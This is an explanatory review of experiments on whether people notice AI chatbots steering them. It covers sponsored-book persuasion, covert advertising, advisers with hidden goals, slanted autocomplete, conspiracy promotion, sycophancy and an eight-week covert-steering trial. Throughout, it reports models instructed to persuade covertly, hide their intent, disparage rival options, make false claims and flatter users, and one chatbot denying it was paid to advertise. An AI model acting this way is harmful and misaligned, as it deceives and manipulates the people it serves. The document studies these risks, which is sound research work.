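Participants in the chat conditions talked to one of five models current in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those who reported bias after choosing a book marked the favoured titles on a list of everything the system had recommended.

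| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Placement in chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

Accuracy is the share of the marked books that were sponsored, and the detection score roughly equals the two columns before it multiplied together.

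Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and people using the search page did so only slightly more often. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that only listed the sponsored book first raised the share by 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised it much more, with all five models. The share choosing a sponsored book then ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, but each model had only about 80 participants and the differences between models were not statistically reliable.

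### Most people suspected nothing

More than three-quarters of the people whom the chatbot pushed hard reported no bias. Those who did report bias usually marked the right books, so wrong guesses explain little of the low detection score.

In the persuasion condition, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias. Even if everyone who reported bias had chosen a sponsored book, nearly two-thirds of the people who chose one would have reported no bias. Some of them would have picked the same book without any persuasion.

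The survey can't show whether the others overlooked the lopsided praise or noticed it and took it for enthusiasm. The researchers asked only those who said yes to mark the favoured books. Some who said no might have marked the right one if asked to guess.

Estimating d′ requires a false-alarm rate, but no group in the experiment used a completely neutral chatbot. The group with placement in chat comes closest, because its chatbot described every book neutrally. Using that group's 10.7% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.48 for persuasion and 0.19 for hidden persuasion. Using the search group's 11.7% gives about 0.43 and 0.14. People with a d′ of 0.48 and no bias towards answering yes or no would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

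These estimates are probably a little low. Some people in the placement group may have noticed that the chatbot put certain books first, since the group marked sponsored books more often than guessing would explain. If a truly neutral chatbot had led only 7% to report bias, d′ would rise to 0.71 for persuasion and 0.42 for hidden persuasion. But the difference between 14.6% and 10.7% could easily be due to chance, so people may have been unable to detect the hidden persuasion at all. The hidden and labelled conditions also ran in February, after the other three, so comparisons between the two batches are less reliable than comparisons within one.

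### What it cost to hide the persuasion

Velez and colleagues argued that stronger steering would be easier to detect. The e-book experiment supports this, because instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced both persuasion and reports of bias. Compared with neutral placement in chat, open persuasion produced about 34 extra sponsored choices and about 12 extra reports of bias per 100 shoppers. Hidden persuasion produced about 14 extra choices and 4 extra reports. A company hiding its persuasion would therefore lose about 21 sales per 100 shoppers and avoid about 8 reports.

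That might be a bad trade for a shop whose customers never return. The company behind Ana's assistant has more to lose, because one suspicion could end a relationship that produces sales for years. In both conditions the chatbot gained roughly three sales for each extra report of bias, so hiding seems to have weakened the steering without much reducing the number of reports per sale. But the hidden condition produced so few extra reports that its ratio is very uncertain.

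Salvi and colleagues also compared how the models described sponsored and other books. Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and almost no others. They also often tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes, attached warnings to its rivals and described them in a few flat words. When told to hide their intent, the models cut back sharply on the personal appeals and flat descriptions, but less on the warnings. They still wrote an average of 29 more words about a sponsored book than about each of the others, despite an instruction to keep the lengths similar.

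Warnings and flat descriptions of rival books predicted sponsored choices better than praise did. This is only a correlation, since the models picked their tactics to suit each conversation. If the tactics did affect choices, even a careful shopper could miss the slant. Ana could check everything the assistant says about a Norvel kettle and find it accurate, because the slant is in its warning about a competitor's kettle. She never buys that kettle, so she never learns whether the warning was fair.

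### "Sponsored" labels in a chat

Labels and an advance warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. The true effect could range from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. But people using the labelled chatbot still chose sponsored books twice as often as those using a chatbot that described every book neutrally. Labels on paid articles similarly raise recognition of the advertising more than they lower people's intention to buy.

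Only 39.9% of these participants reported bias, even though the researchers had told them about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that a chatbot that openly promotes a book isn't biased. Their answers would then show how they define "bias" but little about what they noticed. The models occasionally made matters worse by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

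In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a less prominent label, a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an advertisement. They told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality and gave them everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group used an ordinary chatbot, a second used a chatbot that worked products into its answers, and a third used the second chatbot with the link added. Roughly half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four clicked it.

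Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular. Ana could explain the Norvel recommendations in the same way.

Repetition made others suspicious. When the chatbot mentioned the same food brand a third time, one participant asked whether it was a "spokesbot". Another asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. Asking an assistant directly is therefore an unreliable test, although it might be the first one Ana thinks of.

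The chatbot advertised about eight times per conversation, presumably more often than a company would if it wanted to avoid notice. Even so, people who used GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with no advertisements. Some apparently mistook the product links for references. Each of these groups had only about 30 people, so the higher ratings need confirmation.

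### Which assistants carry advertisements

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the market in May 2026. Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them in their chatbots. OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT at the time and had promised that they would not alter the chatbot's replies. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. American rules require companies to label advertising.

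OpenAI has promised not to do what these experiments tested, which was to have a chatbot write its answers to sell something. Tang and Shin consider that practice only a step away. Their experiment can't show whether any company will take that step, but it suggests that many users wouldn't notice if one did. Company policies can also change. Salvi and colleagues point out that the industry had earlier described advertising in chat as a "last resort". Ana couldn't tell from reading her own conversations whether a company was keeping such a promise.

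### Finding out and choosing it anyway

After choosing a book, participants in the e-book experiment could keep it or swap it for one dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion condition, 152 of 404 people kept their book at first. Of those, 26 then switched to the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to their book. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions and three points with placement in chat. It fell by one point with search, which could be chance.

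The evidence is too weak to support Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. They based it on the finding that most people who had kept their book continued to do so. But in every condition, more than 60% of participants had already given up their book for a dollar, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. The steered participants placed about as little value on their choices as everyone else did. The figures also include people whose book nobody had promoted and who had little reason to reconsider, so the share who changed their minds may have been larger among those with a sponsored book.

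An older experiment suggests that even people who notice steering on their own may still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain chat for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then say which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers instructed the assistant to subtly steer half of the people towards the first book and half towards the second, without lying.

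One participant liked fantasy and crime novels, so *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, seemed the better fit. The assistant admitted this, then asked whether it wasn't exciting to try a different genre. When the participant agreed, the assistant praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood*. The participant ended up leaning towards that book and thanked the assistant.

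Werner and colleagues estimate that reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. Despite the paper's title, 61% said afterwards that the assistant had been trying to influence them. We can't calculate d′ because there was no unsteered group. But the researchers also asked which book the assistant had favoured, and 96% of those who had noticed steering answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the 4% who were wrong were guessing, about another 4% would have guessed correctly, which leaves about 56% of all participants who could tell which way the assistant was pushing.

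Steering still worked on people who noticed it. It seemed to work better on those who didn't, but that difference could be due to chance. This doesn't show that noticing is useless, because the researchers asked about influence only after people had chosen. Some may have become suspicious only when they read the question. Others may have noticed the push while choosing and decided that the arguments were good. The e-book experiment also asked its questions after people had chosen, so even its 22.3% may overstate how many suspected anything at the time.

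### Bad advice from a helpful adviser

In both book experiments, the steered choice could suit the reader well. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead tested chatbots that steered people towards options designed to be worse, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. PNAS published the final version in September 2026. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had one best option and three inferior ones. An inferior product might be oversold or tie the buyer to a subscription, and an inferior response to a problem might be to avoid it.

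Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three advisers. The first tried to help them. The second had a hidden goal. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), its instructions awarded 100 points if the user settled on a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior one and none for the best. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The two advisers with the hidden goal raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Adding the tactics didn't reliably increase the effect.

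Most people still called these advisers helpful. For purchases, 97.5% called the honest adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the adviser with only a hidden goal and 78.9% for the one that also had tactics. For personal problems, the adviser with only a hidden goal did about as well as the honest one.

People can rate an adviser as helpful and still be suspicious of it. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned them. Among those who discussed purchases, 13.2% of people whose adviser had only a hidden goal brought up ulterior motives, compared with 28.9% of people whose adviser also had tactics. In the second group, the shares who called the adviser helpful and who mentioned ulterior motives add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people did both.

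Nobody who discussed purchases with the honest adviser mentioned an ulterior motive. The percentages imply groups of about 40 people, and with the usual correction for small samples, d′ is about 1.2 for the hidden goal alone and 1.7 with tactics. These people detected steering better than the e-book shoppers did, even though few of them voiced suspicion. However, the estimates depend heavily on the count of zero for the honest adviser. If two people had voiced suspicion of it, d′ would have been only about 0.5 and 1.0. Suspicion was rarer for personal problems (8.1% and 9.7%, against 2.5% for the honest adviser), and those differences could be due to chance.

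### Why the detection rates differ so much

Depending on which experiment one cites, about one person in seven notices a chatbot's steering, or three in five. The studies gave people different information and counted different things as noticing:

| Study | What participants knew beforehand | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | Nothing about promotion | Reporting bias when asked | 22.3% |
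| Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Nothing about promotion | Reporting bias when asked | 14.6% |
| Werner and colleagues | The assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell certain books | Saying, when asked, that it tried to influence their choice | 61% |
| Tang and colleagues, labelled | The study was about the chatbot's personality | Noticing the "Sponsored" link | About half |
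| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Nothing about hidden goals | Mentioning ulterior motives without being asked | 13.2% and 28.9% |

Werner and colleagues made people think about a possible motive for persuasion before the conversation began, which research on sales clerks suggests makes people use their knowledge of persuasion. They also asked a more pointed question and offered a bonus for correct answers about the steering. All of this would make people more willing to say yes. If 42% of an unsteered group would have said yes, then 61% of their participants would have done so even if they had been no more sensitive than the e-book shoppers (d′ of 0.48).

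That can't be the whole explanation, because people who said yes on general suspicion alone would have named the wrong book more often. The task was also easier because participants heard about the same two novels for several minutes, and the assistant named the favoured one about 1.7 times as often as the other. In the e-book experiment, each new search brought five new books and a different sponsored one, so no title or brand kept coming up. Ana's case falls in between, since the assistant always favours Norvel but she seldom sees two Norvel recommendations in the same week.

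The figures can't show whether newer models are better at hiding their aims. The experiment with GPT-4 has the highest detection rate and the one with the 2026 models has some of the lowest, but the experiments also used different instructions, questions and choices. To find out, researchers would have to run the same task with old and new models.

In all four experiments, the chatbot was new to the participants. They used it for half an hour at most in the three shopping and advertising experiments, so they had no chance to build the kind of trust that Ana has. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use could either strengthen the persuasion or make people more sceptical. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people with more trust in AI tended to make worse purchases, but the association was not statistically significant and concerned trust in AI generally rather than in the assistant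 they used.

Familiarity may also help. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 173 of the 179 participants had used ChatGPT before, and some recognised the advertising immediately because chatbots didn't normally behave that way. They were comparing an unfamiliar chatbot with one they knew. None of them could compare a chatbot with its own earlier answers, as Ana could, because theirs had been steering them from the start.

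## Opinions that moved without their owners noticing

Even if Ana had saved the assistant's answers from May, she would have no record of her own opinions. The shopping experiments mostly asked people about the chatbot's behaviour, while other researchers have measured how people's opinions changed and asked whether anything had influenced them.

### A writing assistant with an opinion

Many email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues built a similar tool that made slanted suggestions, and published two experiments with it in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

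*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. In a survey afterwards, people who wrote with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect.

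In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's new answer with their old one. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's didn't move.

In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

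In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar tool, replaying each person's writing session during the interview. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out their own ideas, so they spent their time judging and developing the tool's ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. But in the logs of 1,291 sessions, seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly.

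Suppose Ana is writing an online review of her blender and the assistant suggests a sentence about its quiet motor. She can delete the sentence, but she is now thinking about the motor and may never get to the price.

### How many were wrong about themselves

These results don't prove that most of the writers changed their minds without noticing. If a quarter of them shifted by two points each and the rest didn't shift at all, the average shift would be half a point, and three-quarters of the writers would be right to deny any influence.

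An earlier experiment with 1,506 people, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), shows the difficulty. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was, compared with 35% of those who had no slanted assistant. That is a net change of about 10 people in 100. The researchers also asked the people with slanted assistants about the suggestions:

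| What participants reported | Assistant shared their opinion | Assistant opposed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| The assistant inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

More people acknowledged an influence than would have had to change their opinions to produce the net change, though they may not have been the people whose opinions moved. The researchers didn't ask the control group these questions, so we don't know how often people report an influence that wasn't there. Still, people noticed a slant more often when it went against them. Ana likes Norvel more with each purchase, so she may become less likely to notice the slant as it succeeds.

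The experiment also suggests that people's memory of an old opinion can shift along with the opinion, which might help explain why they miss the change. The researchers asked participants what they had thought of social media before the task. The slanted assistants changed these answers by 14% of a standard deviation and current opinions by about 20%. If both moved in the same direction, people who compared their present opinion with the one they remembered would see only about a third of the change. This is a rough calculation from one experiment.

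### Why a warning made no difference

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and others right afterwards. The researchers expected this to reduce the shift in participants' opinions, but it didn't in either group.

The experiments couldn't show why people's opinions shifted, but Williams-Ceci gave Dolan several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, or work out what they think by looking at what they wrote. The suggested arguments may also be the ones that come to mind when people answer the survey. A warning beforehand doesn't necessarily interrupt any of these processes, and a warning afterwards comes when the essay is finished.

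A warning about bias also doesn't refute the tool's arguments. A writer convinced by the constitutional argument against the death penalty needn't abandon it because the tool was slanted, although she should wonder what the tool left out. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings may have to appear alongside the suggestions, and Smith and colleagues reduced a chatbot's influence with disclosures during the conversation.

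### Defending choices they never made

People can also be wrong about what they chose a minute ago. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Some participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

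In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) used the same trick on voters during a close Swedish election. Participants stated how they intended to vote and answered a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers altered the answers by sleight of hand to put each person in the opposite camp, then asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted the altered overall score.

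Some people who stayed silent may have noticed an odd answer and assumed they had ticked the wrong box. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers than untouched ones, even when they didn't detect the alteration. So a confidence rating can pick up doubt that a yes-or-no question misses. Unlike the Swedish researchers, Rieznik and colleagues found no change in how people intended to vote.

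Evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), by Strandberg and colleagues, reports shifts that were still present a week later and were larger among people who had argued for the altered answer. *Depolarizing American voters* reports only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily". In *Self-delivered misinformation*, which tested memory rather than political opinion, people who missed an alteration to one of their answers later changed that answer in the altered direction 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

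According to *The right face at the wrong place*, the strength of a person's preference affects whether they detect a swap. Weak preferences, such as Ana's about kettles, are presumably the easiest to replace. An assistant that stores notes about its users could exploit this by reminding Ana that she cares more about sturdiness than price, when she said the opposite in May. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that did this.

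### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it. The first three of their four studies used versions of GPT-4o:

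| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to argue truthfully (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first study, people's trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. The gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gap in the second study could be due to chance. In the same paper's pooled analysis, trust was higher after arguments against the theory, so the difference is weak evidence that misleading people earns their trust.

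A firmer result is that people did not rate the misleading chatbot lower. In the first two studies, they rated its arguments as stronger than the other chatbot's and the two chatbots as about equally unbiased, although the one promoting the theory made false claims far more often.

These participants may have known that they had changed their minds, since they moved the same slider twice within minutes. But many apparently didn't notice how unreliable the evidence was. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% during the conversation.

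The researchers then told everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory that it had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The belief of the person worried about aircraft dropped to 10%. This correction worked, unlike the Cornell team's general notice, perhaps because it answered specific claims. But it came immediately, from researchers who had the whole transcript, so it can't show what would happen after months of steering.

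The truthful chatbot is the most similar to Ana's assistant. It sometimes ended up arguing against the theory, which explains part of the drop in its effect. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Rebutting false statements would do little to protect Ana from that.

Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. These findings suggest opposite predictions for someone who both trusts AI and uses it often.

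### Do flattering chatbots seem objective?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One treated the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other treated them as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends and trusted the chatbot more.

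Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants judged the flattering and unflattering chatbots objective at the same rate, and concludes that participants couldn't tell when a chatbot was too agreeable. But in the live experiment, the researchers instructed the unflattering chatbot to condemn the user, so it was slanted too, and participants may have been right to rate the two equally. A third chatbot with no instruction either way would have made a better comparison.

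Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* provides stronger evidence that people judge bias lopsidedly. Participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern in trust in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, where 200 people discussed policy questions and trusted an assistant less when its instructions put accuracy before agreement than when it had no special instructions. In a separate test where a user kept pushing for wrong answers, the less trusted version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version.

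Lowering people's opinion of a chatbot doesn't necessarily protect them from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a banner above a flattering chatbot warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The banner made people rate the chatbot as slightly less objective and trustworthy, but it didn't reliably change how much they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out a small benefit.

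### Perhaps the arguments were good

A defender of these assistants could say that people changed their minds because they read good reasons, which is how advice is supposed to work. The Cornell results partly fit this view. The suggestion about the death penalty contained a reason, and even people who accepted no suggestions could have read them. However, the same kind of arguments changed opinions less when presented as a fixed list, which counts against this view. But people may skim a list and read more carefully when a suggestion interrupts their own sentence.

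Choice blindness is harder to explain this way, because nobody gave participants an argument for the altered answer, and they made up their own. In the conspiracy experiments, people did respond to reasons, which would explain why rebuttals worked, but many of the reasons were false. A person can therefore be persuaded by reasons and still be steered, if someone with a hidden goal invented or selected those reasons.

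Researchers can test whether an argument changed someone's opinion by discrediting the argument and seeing whether the opinion changes back. This is a better test than asking people why they changed their minds, because people readily explain choices they never made. Suppose Ana came to think highly of Norvel after the assistant told her that its kettles last longer, and a reliable test then shows that they don't. If the argument persuaded her, her opinion should fall back. If repetition or the praise she wrote in her own review swayed her, more of the change should remain. Researchers could also vary the quality of the arguments, because people who are weighing reasons should respond much more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

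Neither test would show whether the assistant had chosen its reasons fairly. Researchers would have to give Ana the evidence the assistant left out and see whether she kept her opinion. Salvi and colleagues told shoppers which books were sponsored, but shoppers couldn't learn from that what a fair description of the other books would have been.

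## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

In most of these experiments, people talked for a few minutes to a chatbot they had never used before. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested a situation closer to Ana's. They gave several thousand American voters an assistant for everyday use, let them get used to it for about a month, and then secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about one policy.

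### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant looked and worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked people who already used an AI assistant to bring a summary of their preferences, so the new one would know something about them from the start.

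For four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. On 4 August the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- **Covert steering (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
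- **One overt conversation (632 people).** The assistant had no such instruction either, but in the final survey these people talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also care about it. A non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied the policy as a response to jobs lost to AI.

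Under the hidden instruction, the model could bring up the policy only when a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It could then explain the policy and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each insertion sounded natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced.

### Few openings

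The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the policy mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for everyone in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. The assistant raised the policy in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

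Even 60% overstates the amount of steering, because some mentions didn't argue for the assigned side. By a stricter count, 44% of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued for that side, with an average of 1.2 such conversations per person over the eight weeks. The passages naming the policy were short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

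Arguments for a basic income were easier to make covertly than arguments against it. The assistant often began its criticism by conceding the policy's supposed benefits, but it often praised the policy without mentioning any drawbacks.

### How far opinions moved

The overt conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert steering:

| Compared with people who weren't steered | Eight weeks of covert steering | One overt conversation |
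|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Higher rating for "trying to persuade me" | 0.128 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Higher rating for "felt biased" | 0.120 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

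The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.069, and the one-point change in the imaginary vote could easily be due to chance. Rare exposure to the arguments only partly explains why the effect is so small. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never received an argument, the estimate doubled to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the overt effect.

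Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up in persuasion. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. But there was little opportunity for a build-up, since two-thirds of the group had seen no mention by the fifth week. The researchers also compared people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for persuasion with people who had few. Those with many openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the others, but were no more persuaded. Because the difference was only about one short conversation, this comparison is a poor test of whether dozens would have a cumulative effect.

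The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among people who had discussed a suitable topic within 24 hours of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. The researchers caution against treating this difference as cause and effect because people chose their own topics, but it is what we would expect if a passing remark influenced people for only a few days.

An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that covert steering works better when people are already discussing the subject. In late July, during the weeks meant to build familiarity, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health with a random half of them, and instructions to be balanced with the rest. The slanted version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about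 half as much as the overt conversation on basic income. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey.

That instruction was also secret, so secrecy alone can't explain the weak result on basic income. The pilot let the assistant argue at length on a subject the user had raised. The paper doesn't report whether participants noticed the slant, which would have been valuable to know for this more intensive persuasion.

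### What the users noticed

In the final survey, participants rated how far they agreed with eight statements about the assistant, including that it "felt biased" and that it seemed to be trying to persuade them. The covert group agreed slightly more with both, and the differences only just reached statistical significance after correction for the number of questions. The researchers added these questions to their published plan during the experiment, before the final survey, and treat the results as exploratory.

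A difference of 0.128 standard deviations is easier to interpret as a comparison between two people. Suppose we pick one person at random from the covert group and one from the control group. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the gap between two people's ratings has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the steered person gives the higher rating for persuasion is therefore

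Φ(0.128 / √2) ≈ 54%

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Guessing would give 50%. The overt conversation's difference of 1.55 gives about 86%. Real ratings on a five-point scale will often tie, so these percentages are approximate.

On the same assumptions, 0.128 can also be read as a d′. It is lower than the rough 0.48 for open persuasion in the e-book experiment and close to the 0.19 for hidden persuasion. But 40% of the covert group had seen no mention of basic income, so they had nothing to notice. If the entire difference came from the other 60%, their d′ would be about 0.21, and the 54% would become 56%. Even then, most of them couldn't have told from their own experience that they were being steered.

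We can't tell from the average how many people noticed the assistant was trying to persuade them. The covert group's rating for persuasion was 0.13 points higher on the five-point scale. That could mean 13 people in 100 each moved up one point, or about three in 100 went from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing while everyone else noticed nothing. None of the eight statements was about what the assistant was promoting, so we don't know whether anyone could have named basic income.

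The overt and covert results are also less comparable than the table suggests. People rated the overt chatbot immediately after it had argued with them, and the researchers compared those ratings with ratings of a chat about autumn, which was very unlikely to seem persuasive. People in the covert group rated an assistant they had used for months, mostly for other things.

The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, but they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.113 standard deviations. Their message counts may have stayed similar because the researchers paid for ten conversations a week. Some people may have been less willing because they found the policy asides tiresome, without suspecting a motive. In that case, a company would lose customers even though no one had detected the steering.

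In any case, a drop in trust would be an unreliable sign of manipulation. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people received AI answers with explanations, and they trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct ones. Their trust fell when they repeatedly noticed errors, but recovered after a run of good answers. An assistant that steered users in only a few conversations would produce many such runs.

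### Does stronger steering give itself away?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company may find it difficult to persuade people both effectively and without detection by changing only a chatbot's instructions. Their figures give this some support. For each one-unit increase in how persuasive the chatbot seemed, opinions moved by 0.27 units under covert steering and 0.23 units in the overt conversation, so the covert assistant changed opinions about as much as the overt one for the same increase in suspicion. This comparison is rough, because the covert effect on opinion could be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate.

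Hiding the persuasion may also remove what makes AI persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's advantage over expert human persuaders came mainly from quickly producing large amounts of information. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An assistant that can add only two sentences to an answer about taxes loses most of that advantage.

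A company could also train the model further instead of only editing its instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that further training could make models up to 51% more persuasive. An increase of that size would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05. Further training might matter more in longer conversations, or if it taught a model to find opportunities to persuade that it would miss under a restrained instruction. The company would also need a model that cooperates. Both models in the covert experiment usually did, but Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, though these are a much less respectable cause than basic income.

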